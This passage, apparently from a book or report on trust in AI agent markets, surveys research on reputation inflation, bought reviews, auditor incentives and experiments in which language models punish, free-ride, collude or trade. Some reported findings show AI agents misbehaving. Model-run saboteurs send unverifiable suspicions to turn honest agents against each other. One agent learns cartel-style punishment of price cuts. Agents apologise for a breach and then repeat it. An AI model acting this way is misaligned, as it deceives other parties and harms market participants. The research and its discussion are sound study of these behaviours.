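Buyers can have reasons other than fear of retaliation to rate generously. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online labour market where neither side sees the other's rating before leaving its own. The share of jobs that earned five stars still grew from 33% to 85% in six years.

Ratings might have risen because workers improved, so the researchers compared the stars with what employers wrote. They trained a model on early reviews to predict stars from the text, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become warmer, but too little to explain the rise in ratings, more than half of which was inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

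The platform had also begun asking employers for a private rating that workers would never see. These private ratings fell while the public ratings for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said in private that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28% gave at least four stars in public.

Filippas and colleagues think that ratings keep rising because the meaning of a bad rating keeps changing. When most workers have five stars, four stars can lose somebody a job, so employers who want to avoid that give five, which makes four look even worse. The researchers could test this when the platform, after ten months, started publishing the private ratings as averages over batches of employers, so that workers could not tell who had left which one. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation, but the ratings began to climb at once, while the written comments changed little. Employers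 seem to have been protecting the workers' prospects as well as themselves. If so, any rating that matters enough to discipline a seller also puts pressure on buyers to be lenient.

Software agents needn't be subject to this pressure, though a language model that has learned to be polite might reproduce it. A market could avoid the problem by recording facts, such as whether the file arrived, how old the prices were, and whether the seller gave a refund, instead of opinions. A record that the prices were six weeks old, for example, won't change in meaning over time.

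Many unhappy buyers never leave a rating. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that the median eBay seller had 100% positive ratings and that even a seller in the bottom tenth could have 98%. They proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of its sales instead of by its ratings. For example, a seller with 90 positive ratings and one negative from 100 sales would score 90%, while a seller with 50 positive ratings and no negatives from 100 sales would score 50%. The second seller has the higher score on the usual measure, 100% against 98.9%, even though half of its buyers left no positive rating. The median eBay seller scored 67% on Nosko and Tadelis's measure.

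eBay ran an experiment on its live site in which it gave this measure some weight in the search results shown to a random group of buyers. Those buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again. Silence therefore contains information about quality, but an outsider could not use it because only eBay knew how many sales each seller had made.

Agent markets could do better because anybody can count a seller's sales if payments are public, and an operator can have its agent report on every purchase automatically. Automatic reports would also help with a side effect of one-sided ratings, which is that buyers leave fewer of them. On Amazon's German site, where only buyers' ratings are public, buyers rated about 40% of purchases, compared with roughly 70% on eBay. But once missing reviews count against sellers, they have even more reason to arrange for positive ones.

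### Bought reviews

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. On a typical day in 2020, they found about 23 such groups with about 16,000 members each. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

The reviewer buys the product on Amazon, waits about ten days, posts a five-star review, and then gets a refund through PayPal. About 15% of the products also came with a commission, on average $6.24. Because the reviewer bought the product, Amazon marks the review as a verified purchase. Sellers often ask for long reviews with photographs, and they accept only reviewers who have reviewed other things.

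The researchers followed about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers this way. Many of the products already had good ratings and plenty of reviews. After a seller began buying reviews, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and the average rating rose, but the rating fell back to its old level within two to four weeks. Sales stayed higher for longer, then dropped when the seller stopped buying reviews.

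Sellers might have cut prices or advertised when they bought reviews, so the reviews may not have caused the rise in sales. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Sellers who bought reviews just before the deletions behaved like other sellers who bought them, but benefited much less. Comparing the two groups showed that the fake reviews themselves had raised sales.

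After the fake review campaigns, the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, especially for new products, and the complaints focused on quality. Most of these sellers therefore seem to have been deceiving their customers. Some economists have argued that fake reviews might do little harm, because a good new product has the most to gain from early attention, but customers would have remained satisfied if that were the usual case.

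Amazon eventually deleted about half of the reviews of these products, and the deletions seem well targeted. But on average they came more than 100 days late, long after the seller had made its extra sales. Under the deterrence condition, a high chance of being caught does little to deter sellers when the sanction is losing reviews that have already increased their sales.

An interview in Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews* describes a later study of the network that connects products to their reviewers. Sellers who buy reviews draw on a fairly small group of people, so the same reviewers appear on many suspicious products, which makes those products easy to spot. An operator that reviews its own sellers under false names could avoid this by creating new reviewers for each seller. Investigators would then have to look for a common source of funds instead.

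Sellers can also get undeserved ratings without faking any. *Harvesting Ratings* models a market in which customers rate a product by its value for money, and later customers can't tell whether a good rating reflects quality or a temporary discount. A new seller with a poor product can therefore start with a low price, collect good ratings and then raise the price. The same problem would arise among agents whose reports leave out the price.

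Governments have begun to treat fake reviews as an offence in their own right. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule in force since October 2024 bans buying and selling them, with penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. In December 2025 the agency warned ten companies that they might be breaking the rule. The European Union has banned fake reviews since 2022 and requires traders to explain whether and how they check that reviewers are real customers. Britain's ban took effect in April 2025 and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

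In June 2025 Amazon promised the British authority that it would detect fake reviews faster and ban sellers who use them. The promise also covers "catalogue abuse", in which a seller takes over the page of a well-reviewed product and uses it to sell something else. Replacing an agent's model while keeping its name and ratings is the same trick. These laws work best against sellers with a known address and assets, and do much less about a seller that exists only as a wallet and a web domain.

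### The platform's powers and interests

A marketplace can do much more than publish ratings. Amazon or eBay can see every sale, refund request and message, can often tell from bank details that a "new" seller is an old one, and can act on this information.

*Refunds* are the most direct remedy. Under a money-back guarantee, the platform repays the buyer and tries to recover the money from the seller. Xiang Hui, Maryam Saeedi, Zeqian Shen and Neel Sundaresan reported in 2016 that after eBay introduced its guarantee, the premium for its top-seller badge fell and the market as a whole became more efficient. Buyers had less to lose, so they had less need to rely on reputation.

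*Held payments* make the refund easier. From its early years, the Chinese marketplace Taobao used a payment service that held the buyer's money until the goods arrived, and Airbnb pays a host about a day after the guest checks in. If a platform held each payment of 10 for two hours, the seller from earlier sections who cheats one buyer per second for an hour would have received nothing by the time it was found out. Honest sellers would also wait two hours, which seems a modest burden compared with an entry fee of 21,600.

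The platform can also lower a seller's position in search results, as eBay did in Nosko and Tadelis's experiment, or expel the seller. Hu and colleagues point out that Uber may remove drivers whose rating falls below a threshold. These sanctions do not require buyers to read reviews or boycott anyone.

Whether a platform uses its powers depends partly on how it earns money. A marketplace that takes a 10% commission earns 1 when a freight file sells for 10, whether or not the file arrives. If a cheated buyer would otherwise have bought 20 more files there, and one cheated buyer in five leaves for good, each fraud loses the platform an average of 4 in future commission, so it should expel the cheat. If only one in fifty leaves, the average loss is 0.4 and the platform earns more by keeping the cheat. He et al. make a similar point about fake reviews, which can add to a platform's revenue as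 long as buyers keep trusting it.

Nosko and Tadelis's experiment suggests that cheated buyers leave the platform, and that a platform can gain by steering buyers to better sellers. But a single seller bears little of the loss when a buyer leaves, and a platform with no serious rival may not bear much of it either.

If a guarantee requires the platform to refund 10 from its own funds, the platform loses money by tolerating the cheat once more than one victim in ten makes a successful claim, even if no buyer ever leaves. This is probably the best argument for making agent marketplaces liable for undelivered goods. However, liability also gives the platform a reason to reject valid claims, and dishonest buyers can try to keep the file and get a refund. A buyer's agent that can submit a thousand plausible complaints an hour would make this fraud considerably worse than it is among people.

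Many agents will trade where no platform like eBay exists. A registry that lists sellers without handling payments cannot hold or refund the money, and it may not know how its listings perform. It has a commercial interest in listing many sellers but hardly any of eBay's means of removing bad ones.

### Auditors and who pays them

An auditor can check sellers even when their buyers are silent, mistaken or fake, but those sellers often pay the auditor.

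The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to have their pollution audited every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported unfavorable results risked losing the client. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to change this arrangement for 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random.

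Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories, a step the researchers call *back-checks*. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while 59% were over the limit in back-checks. Many of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that actually exceeded the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest auditors.

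The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. They had reason to take honest reports seriously because the regulator could shut them down. An auditor of freight files would have less effect if nobody acted on its findings.

Because the experiment introduced all four changes together, it can't show how much each contributed. The first two removed the auditors' reason to please their clients, and the last two gave them a reason to be accurate. An agent market would probably need both kinds of change, because an auditor on a fixed fee whose work nobody checks can save money by not testing anything.

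Certificates can also fail by attracting untrustworthy applicants. Benjamin Edelman compared websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, with other sites. He used safety ratings from a separate company that tested sites for spam, malicious downloads and similar problems, and found that 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The seal was easy to get and most valuable to sites that visitors had reason to doubt, so it attracted those sites. Sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau's online programme, which had stricter admission standards, were slightly safer than average.

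The two sets of ratings measured somewhat different things, since TRUSTe certified privacy policies and a site with an accurate policy can still send spam. But visitors who saw the seal were unlikely to make that distinction. In 2014 TRUSTe settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it advertised.

An outdated certificate is a bigger problem for agents because their operators can replace the model an hour after the inspection. The auditor would do better to buy files without notice, using accounts that the seller can't recognise. If a seller sends a bad file one time in ten, 22 such purchases have a 90% chance of including at least one bad file. At a price of 10 per file, they cost 220, or 0.022 per sale for a seller with 10,000 sales. Human inspectors could not work this cheaply, and a market could afford to repeat the purchases every month.

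The auditors would also need back-checks. If the auditor and the back-checker run on the same model, both could make the same mistake and the auditor would still earn its bonus. The second check should therefore use a different method, such as comparing a few prices with actual invoices.

Cheaper testing also does not remove the conflict of interest. A seller who can choose among a hundred auditing agents will choose a lenient one, and may be able to try all of them in an afternoon and publish only the best result. Random assignment prevents this, but someone must require sellers to accept their assigned auditor and pay into the common fund. In Gujarat, the state did this. A marketplace could make both a condition of listing if it were willing to lose the sellers who refuse.

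## Experiments on language models as punishers

Most bystanders, auditors and judges in an agent market would be language models. Researchers have had such models play many of the games that economists designed for people, to see whether they will give up points to punish unfairness. Most do, often more readily than people. But how often they punish, and whom, varies widely with the model and the wording of the prompt.

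### Paying to punish a stranger's offender

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four ordinary models with four *reasoning models*, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. In the third-party game, everyone starts with 100 points. One participant takes 30 from another, who loses 50, and the model can give up 6 of its own points to remove 30 from the taker. In a second game, the model is the victim. It has given its partner 50 points and received nothing, and it can punish on the same terms. The table shows how often six of the models punished and how often they contributed in a public goods game, with 100 trials of each game.

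| Model | Punished as a bystander | Punished as the victim | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 13 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 59 | 4 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 81 | 74 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | 90 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 100 | 79 | 0 |

In every model family, reasoning models contributed less than ordinary ones, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contribution fell only from 99 to 93. As bystanders, OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models punished less on a stranger's behalf than their ordinary models did, while DeepSeek's and Anthropic's punished more.

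GPT-4o almost always punished when a stranger was the victim, but rarely when it was the victim itself. In Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments, human victims punished more harshly than outsiders did. DeepSeek-R1 punished every thief but never contributed any of its own points, so watching who punishes cheats may be a poor way to pick honest trading partners.

These penalties would not have deterred a thief who cared only about points. A 30-point penalty only cancels the gain from stealing, and the average penalty was 29.4 points from GPT-4o and 17.7 from o1. The thief would therefore keep an average profit of 0.6 points under GPT-4o and 12.3 under o1.

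In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) varied both how unfair a split was and how many points an observer had to give up to punish it. In each of 60 rounds, one player divided 30 points with another, either equally or in one of five unequal ways, from 16:14 to 20:10. An observer with 10 points could then wipe out the divider's earnings by giving up a set number of points, from 0 to 9. The observers were 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and 1,017 agents on each of four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each agent's prompt described one of the human participants, including age, gender and scores on five psychological tests.

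All four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. In a situation where people punish half the time, these three models would punish about 92%, 97% and 98% of the time.

People punished more as the split became more unequal, and a rise of about 3 points in the price cut their odds of punishing by more than half. The models behaved as if they had a threshold. They accepted 15:15 splits, punished 16:14 splits at a high rate, and punished at nearly the same rate up to 20:10. They also responded less to the price, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when it was higher. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to the price more like people did. The points had no real value to the models, but people had little at stake too, since their allowance for all 60 rounds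 was worth 6 yuan, less than a dollar.

A market of such observers would catch small breaches that people might overlook, but it would be poor at deterring large ones. If a seller expects the same penalty for slightly outdated freight prices as for an empty file, it has no reason to stop at slightly outdated prices. Someone other than the observer would have to scale the sanction to the offence.

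### How the prompt changes the punisher

Liu and colleagues also asked observers to rate their emotions twice per round, on scales from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. For every model except GPT-3.5, these ratings predicted punishment more closely than they did for people. The correlation between pleasantness ratings and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.19 for people.

When Liu and colleagues removed the emotion questions, people and models both punished less. The drop was larger for GPT-3.5 and the two DeepSeek models than for people, and about the same for o3-mini as for people. The researchers conclude that the models use something like emotion to decide. A simpler explanation is that being asked about feelings just after an unfair split implies that the split deserves a reaction. The researchers gave some people sums to solve instead, which ruled out a general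 effect of answering questions, but they did not run this control on the models.

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, asked agents in a public goods game what others usually contribute and what they ought to contribute. Asking these questions alone raised contributions in all four models they tested, by 0.6 to 1.4 points out of 10.

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) repeated Jordan and colleagues' trust experiment with GPT-4o and found an even stronger effect. An agent saw one player keep all of a $10 stake and could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. Without further instructions, every agent punished. Some agents declined to punish only when the researchers gave them *personas*, descriptions of different backgrounds and personalities.

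The researchers next tested whether other agents trusted punishers more than non-punishers. With personas alone, agents sent about 48% of their money to both groups. When a prompt also asked them to consider what kind of person their partner was, they sent 50% to punishers and 41% to non-punishers. Punishers also returned more, 55% against 45%. Cross and colleagues treat this as a successful replication of the human result, and the effects do run in the same direction. But the persona prompt had already asked each agent how it weighed fairness against its own payoff. An agent that had just described itself as fair would naturally both punish and repay, so the link between punishing and repaying may come from the prompt.

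Agents also punished more often when they knew that their later partner would learn of their decision (64.8%) than when the decision stayed private (48.9%). Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-point difference to concern for reputation and the remaining punishment to an intrinsic preference for fairness. Whatever the motive, an operator in an agent market can make an agent more or less willing to punish by adding a sentence to its instructions.

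Cross and colleagues also let agents pass on gossip about free riders and vote to exclude them from a round. Exclusion raised contributions above the level with gossip alone, as it does among people, but only after the researchers told the agents to work out how to maximise their long-term earnings. Muralidharan and colleagues had agents rate one another, and agents with poor ratings got fewer chances to join groups. Fewer than 1% of agents lost their place altogether. The ratings identified low contributors but improved those agents' next contributions only slightly. Letting agents talk before contributing had a much larger effect.

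### Choosing a group with sanctions

An agent in a real market could avoid sanctions by trading somewhere that has none. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models this choice, following an experiment on people that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in 2006.

Seven agents, all running the same model, played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first joined either a sanctioning institution or a sanction-free one, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that institution's common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and shared it equally among the institution's members. Members of the sanctioning institution then had 20 more tokens to spend on one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. At that rate, a bystander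 could cancel the dishonest freight seller's extra gain of 6 by spending 2.

| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 study) | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | Near zero by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
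| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The ordinary models contributed between 69% and 94% of their tokens, and the reasoning models between 27% and 63%. The o1 models often free-rode. At low and medium effort, o3-mini seldom free-rode and steadily gave about 10 tokens regardless of what the others did. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each.

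Agents also explained each decision, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into categories. Cooperative arguments were 63 percentage points more common in groups that became more cooperative than in groups that drifted into defection. The defecting groups more often cited the game-theoretic equilibrium, the benefit of free-riding or a wish to keep things simple. One o1-mini agent in the sanction-free institution wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", since nobody there could penalise it. This is correct under that institution's rules, but the agent could have joined the other institution, where groups that cooperated earned more.

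Every model preferred rewards to punishment, and GPT-4o never punished. Rewards worked because nearly all the other agents were cooperative copies of the same model, but they would be a costly way to keep a mixed market honest. Suppose 95 of 100 sellers deliver and 5 cheat, and each unit of reward costs the giver one unit. Giving each honest seller the 6 it could have gained by cheating costs 570, while punishing the five cheats costs 10. A market of reward-giving agents would also resemble the online marketplaces where nearly everyone has five stars.

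### When punishment backfires

More recent tests suggest that models can punish heavily without increasing cooperation. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a public goods game with twelve fairly small open-weight models. Groups of four played ten rounds, and in some runs each agent could give up 1 point to remove 3 from another. In four of the nine models with usable comparisons, the option to punish lowered final contributions, in the worst case by about half of the points each agent could contribute. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most points on punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

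Part of the reason may be that models punish the wrong players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a similar game in which punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size. Some of the models punished high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues suspected that people who did this were taking revenge for earlier punishment, but these models did it in the first round, before anyone had punished them. The 32-billion-parameter version tended to punish low contributors instead, so larger models may choose their targets better.

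Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had already found this difference between models in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). They had twelve agents repeatedly decide how much to donate to one another. After each game, the more successful half survived and passed their strategies on to new agents. When Vallinder and Hughes added costly punishment, groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up with more resources and groups running on Gemini 1.5 Flash with fewer. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) recounts that Claude punished sparingly and Gemini too much.

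In an early test of Axelrod's metanorms, Horiguchi and colleagues found in 2024 that language model agents can evolve the habit of punishing those who fail to punish cheats. But in two of the ten runs that started with agents prompted to be very bold and very vengeful, nearly every agent ended up cheating. Agents in those two runs punished those who tried to punish the cheats, apparently because they saw such punishment as disrupting order. Boyd and Richerson's theorem allows for this outcome.

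A model that is willing to punish may still choose a penalty too small to deter defection. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), a preliminary study, found that defectors took over the population by the second round of evolution when the model chose the size of the penalty. When the researchers set high penalties, cooperative strategies won. A market would therefore do better to set the amounts in advance.

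Language models seem inclined to leave punishment to an authority. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents in 30 separate runs discussed what rules their community should have. They proposed many penalties for an overseer or the system itself to apply, but never a rule requiring members to punish one another at their own expense. Such a rule did appear when an evolutionary search produced the rules instead. The agents' preference matches the ethnographic record, in which groups usually authorise punishment together.

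But an authority can be corrupted. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), a study of corruption among cooperating agents, uses a game in which one leader sees every contribution and can fine the other members. A leader who took bribes from free riders could choose not to fine them, a possibility that Milgrom and colleagues' model of the honest judge could not rule out. The leader also cannot fine members more than they have, so fines would not work on a seller that keeps its wallet empty.

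### The objection from prompts and familiar games

In all these experiments, the prompt states what game the model is playing and what the points are worth. Anagnou and Salge object that the behaviour may therefore come from the experimenter. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to maximise the units they had at the end. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no goal, but their prompt named a public goods game, which probably appears many times in a model's training text. A model that punishes in such a game might be following the stated payoffs or imitating what people did in published experiments.

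Human experiments also prescribe payoffs, but Anagnou and Salge point out that researchers know a lot about what people care about outside the laboratory and very little about what language models respond to there. Their example is a procurement agent that is told to "get a good deal" and whose training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent. It receives no score for either, so its behaviour towards a dishonest supplier would be hard to predict from games with explicit points.

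Bin Tareaf tested whether language models imitate human play by changing the payoffs of the *ultimatum game*. In this game, one player offers a share of 100 points, and the other can accept it or reject it, which normally leaves both with nothing. People tend to reject offers below about a third, which punishes the stingy player. In the altered version, anyone who rejected an offer received 40 points, so the best strategy was to reject everything below 40. Only one of the twelve models used that threshold, and it was the only one trained for reasoning. Qwen3-32B began rejecting offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was close to the human one and too low for this game. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40.

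Some prompt changes that carried no information also had large effects. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order in which a prisoner's dilemma prompt listed the two actions, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. Other results were more robust. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the game's parameters and retold it as a story, Llama 3.3 70B still mostly cooperated and o1-mini still defected.

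The objection means that a punishment rate measured in a game can't safely be assumed to hold in a market. It matters less to whether agents *can* punish, because real operators will write prompts too, and a platform could instruct its auditing agents to sanction empty deliveries. But an ordinary trader whose purchasing agent spends money punishing those who cheat others can edit the prompt to stop it. The trader would then be choosing to leave punishment to others (second-order free-riding), however willing the underlying model is to punish.

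Anagnou and Salge propose a test that does not need an artificial game. Researchers could replay the logs of a working agent market without the channels agents use to reward or sanction one another, and see whether fair dealing continues. If it does, the sanctions were not sustaining it. They also advise measuring what agents do instead of what they write, since an agent may apologise for a breach and then repeat it.

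### Punishment among price-fixers

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) introduces a way to measure punishment by what agents do. A *cartel* is a group of competitors who keep prices high to share the profits a monopolist would make. It survives only if members who undercut the others end up worse off. High prices alone don't prove that a cartel exists, because agents may charge too much out of habit or because they misread the market.

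Tran and Yu's audit copies a running market, including every agent's history and the random numbers that will shape its later choices. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price for a single period. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63. If the other seller drops to 1.63 in the next period in the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut. A seller that cares only about its current profit would also match part of a cut, between 29% and 44% in this market, so the audit uses that response as a baseline. It classifies a response as punishment if the other seller matches more of the cut than that and the cut does not pay.

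They used it on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that learned to set prices by trial and error. What it learned depended on the rival it trained against. The table shows how it then behaved against a copy of itself.

| Rival during training | Price | Response to a 10% cut | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Close to the competitive level | None | A fixed markup |
| One that copied its last price | About twice its cost | None | To avoid being undercut in return |
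| One that often undercut it | About twice its cost | Matched in full in the clearest runs | To copy price cuts |

The last two pairs charged the same high price and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so an observer could not have distinguished them by price or profit. In the second row, a seller gained by undercutting its copy, because the agent had learned to avoid being punished but had not learned to punish others. In the third row, undercutting by 10% lost money in four of nine training runs, but even there, cuts of up to 5% still paid.

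A price war would have been profitable and deterred the undercutting rival for ten periods, but no language model learned to wage one unaided. In roughly 40,000 responses to undercutting, the models tried a price war only 5 to 23 times per run, too rarely to learn from it. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war, the model learned to wage one in all four runs. In three of those runs, it did so only in situations like those where they had forced it. An agent trained to punish sellers of empty files might likewise fail to punish a seller of invented prices.

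Among nine larger models that were prompted to set prices but not trained in the market, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have matched 37% of it. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Many agents wrote about retaliation or price wars, but only GPT-5.2 acted on it, which supports Anagnou and Salge's advice to ignore what agents write. Tran and Yu did not test other companies' leading models, so the result is little evidence of how common such punishment is among the most capable agents.

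Matching a price cut is also easier than punishing a cheat, because the seller is protecting its own sales, whereas a bystander to the file trade has lost nothing. But both require an agent to notice that another agent has broken a pattern and penalize it. Agents that can enforce honest delivery could therefore enforce a minimum price too. The minimum price may be easier to enforce, because any agent can ask a seller for its price and see an undercut at once, while only the buyer knows whether a file arrived.

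A platform could use Tran and Yu's method to check for both kinds of enforcement. It would make a seller deliver an empty file in one copy of the market and cut its price by 10% in another. Other agents should avoid the seller in the first copy but not punish it in the second. This test requires copies of the agents, which independent operators may refuse to provide, so the platform might have to use a replica of the market with agents built to resemble theirs.

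## Simulated markets that compare enforcement rules

Researchers tested ostracism on software agents well before they could build agents from language models. From about 2006, Adrian Perreau de Pinninck, Carles Sierra and Marco Schorlemmer simulated networks in which one program reached another through intermediaries, which could refuse to connect known rule-breakers. Those programs followed fixed strategies, whereas language-model agents can make promises, spread rumours and ignore the tools a market offers them. A rule that works in theory may therefore fail because the agents don't use it. Several recent studies put language-model agents into a simulated market, change the rules and compare the results.

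### Eight sets of rules in one market

Ng and Shen (2026) ran the widest comparison in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Their market has three goods and 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent can produce only one of the goods. It loses 1 for each unit it makes and gains 3 for each unit it consumes of the other two goods. There is no money, so agents barter. An agent that makes two units and swaps them for one unit of each other good nets 4 in a round, while an agent that doesn't trade gains nothing. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back.

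Each agent could trade only with seven to nine neighbours. It could message them privately or broadcast to the whole market, and it had a record of each past partner's behaviour. Its instructions were to care only about its own total.

The market ran for 200 rounds. After round 50, Ng and Shen added four programmed defectors, who always took the goods and never delivered. They added four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150, when defectors made up 47% of the market. The table shows the average gain per honest agent, summed over the rounds.

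| Rule | How it worked | Rounds 1–50, no defectors | Rounds 151–200, 16 defectors | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the swap if both sides ask it to | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents see public scores, cut links to some neighbours and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| Governance | A regulator warns, fines and suspends agents automatically | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
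| Communication only | Messages and memory, no formal rule | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
| Contracts | Two agents can sign a contract with a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone sees a score based on each agent's past trades | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Complaints court | A victim pays 1 to complain; a guilty agent pays 5, of which the victim gets 3 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Any agent can anonymously pay 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

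The market with communication only still had informal checks on cheating. Its agents dealt with the same neighbours for 200 rounds, remembered who had cheated them and could warn everyone else, which is much of what ostracism requires. Their gains fell by only 11% between the first 50 rounds and the last 50.

The defectors were programs that no penalty could deter, so the comparison shows how well each rule protects honest traders from such cheats. It provides less evidence about whether penalties would discourage a seller who weighs 10 against 4.

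### Why mediation won

At the start of the session, the agents proposed designs for the mediator and voted on them. A design specifies how the mediator acts when both sides delegate a trade to it and how it acts when only one side does. For example, it might carry out the agreed swap if both sides delegate and cancel it if only one does. When both sides delegate, the goods change hands together and neither side can cheat. Delegating is free, so an honest agent loses nothing by agreeing to it, and a partner who refuses looks suspicious.

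Agents sent 57.8% of their trades through the mediator, and no agent cheated in the rest. Ng and Shen suggest that having a mediator available deterred cheating even in direct trades. Agents may also have traded directly only with partners they already trusted. They read in their prompt that delegating to the mediator was their "strongest tool against defection" and that they should do it when a partner had cheated before, which probably made them delegate more.

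The mediator was part of the simulation software, so it was honest and free to use. A real mediator would have to cover its expenses. If 5% of freight sellers cheat, a buyer loses 0.5 per purchase on average and would pay at most that much for a guaranteed exchange. Buyers will therefore want to pay less for the mediator as it gets better at keeping cheats out of the market. A real mediator could also cheat, which the next section discusses.

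Ng and Shen then tested the mediated market against sabotage by replacing the programmed defectors with saboteurs that ran on DeepSeek-V3. The saboteurs still cheated in every trade, and they also wrote messages to turn honest agents against each other. The most damaging of six versions mentioned a real trade and added a suspicion that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best rates for someone else. Trades between honest agents fell by 28.5% in the 50 rounds after the saboteurs arrived, and honest agents' total gain fell by 13.3%, to 1350. The agents had chosen their mediator before the saboteurs joined, so the attack did not test whether a hostile group could vote in a bad one.

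The crudest saboteurs raised honest agents' gains by 14%. Ng and Shen think these saboteurs gave the other agents more opportunities to trade, but the increase could also be due to chance, because every figure in the study comes from a single run on a single model. If chance can change a result by 14%, the differences between communication only, governance, contracts and global reputation mean little. Mediation's lead of 29% over communication only is harder to attribute to chance, as are the deficits of 30% for the court and 43% for costly sanctions.

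### Why sanctions and the court did worse than no rule

Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for sanctions to second-order free-riding, since each agent left the punishing to others. They think the filing fee and the fine of 2 for an invalid complaint kept victims away from the court. These explanations would explain why cheats went unpunished, but not why the sanctions and court markets did worse than the one with only communication. A market whose sanctions go unused should do about as well as one without sanctions. The sanctions and court markets were also far behind in the first 50 rounds, before any defector had arrived.

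Agents may have punished too much. Each point spent on a sanction destroys four points in total, so spending about 12 points per round across all 18 agents would explain the whole gap. The models in the previous section that punished most heavily did similar damage. Overuse is less likely to explain the court's result. Each complaint costs the parties a total of 3 points whether it succeeds or fails, so the agents would have had to file about 13 per round. The threat of complaints may have made agents trade less, or the run may just have gone badly. Ng and Shen do not report the counts of sanctions and complaints that would settle the question.

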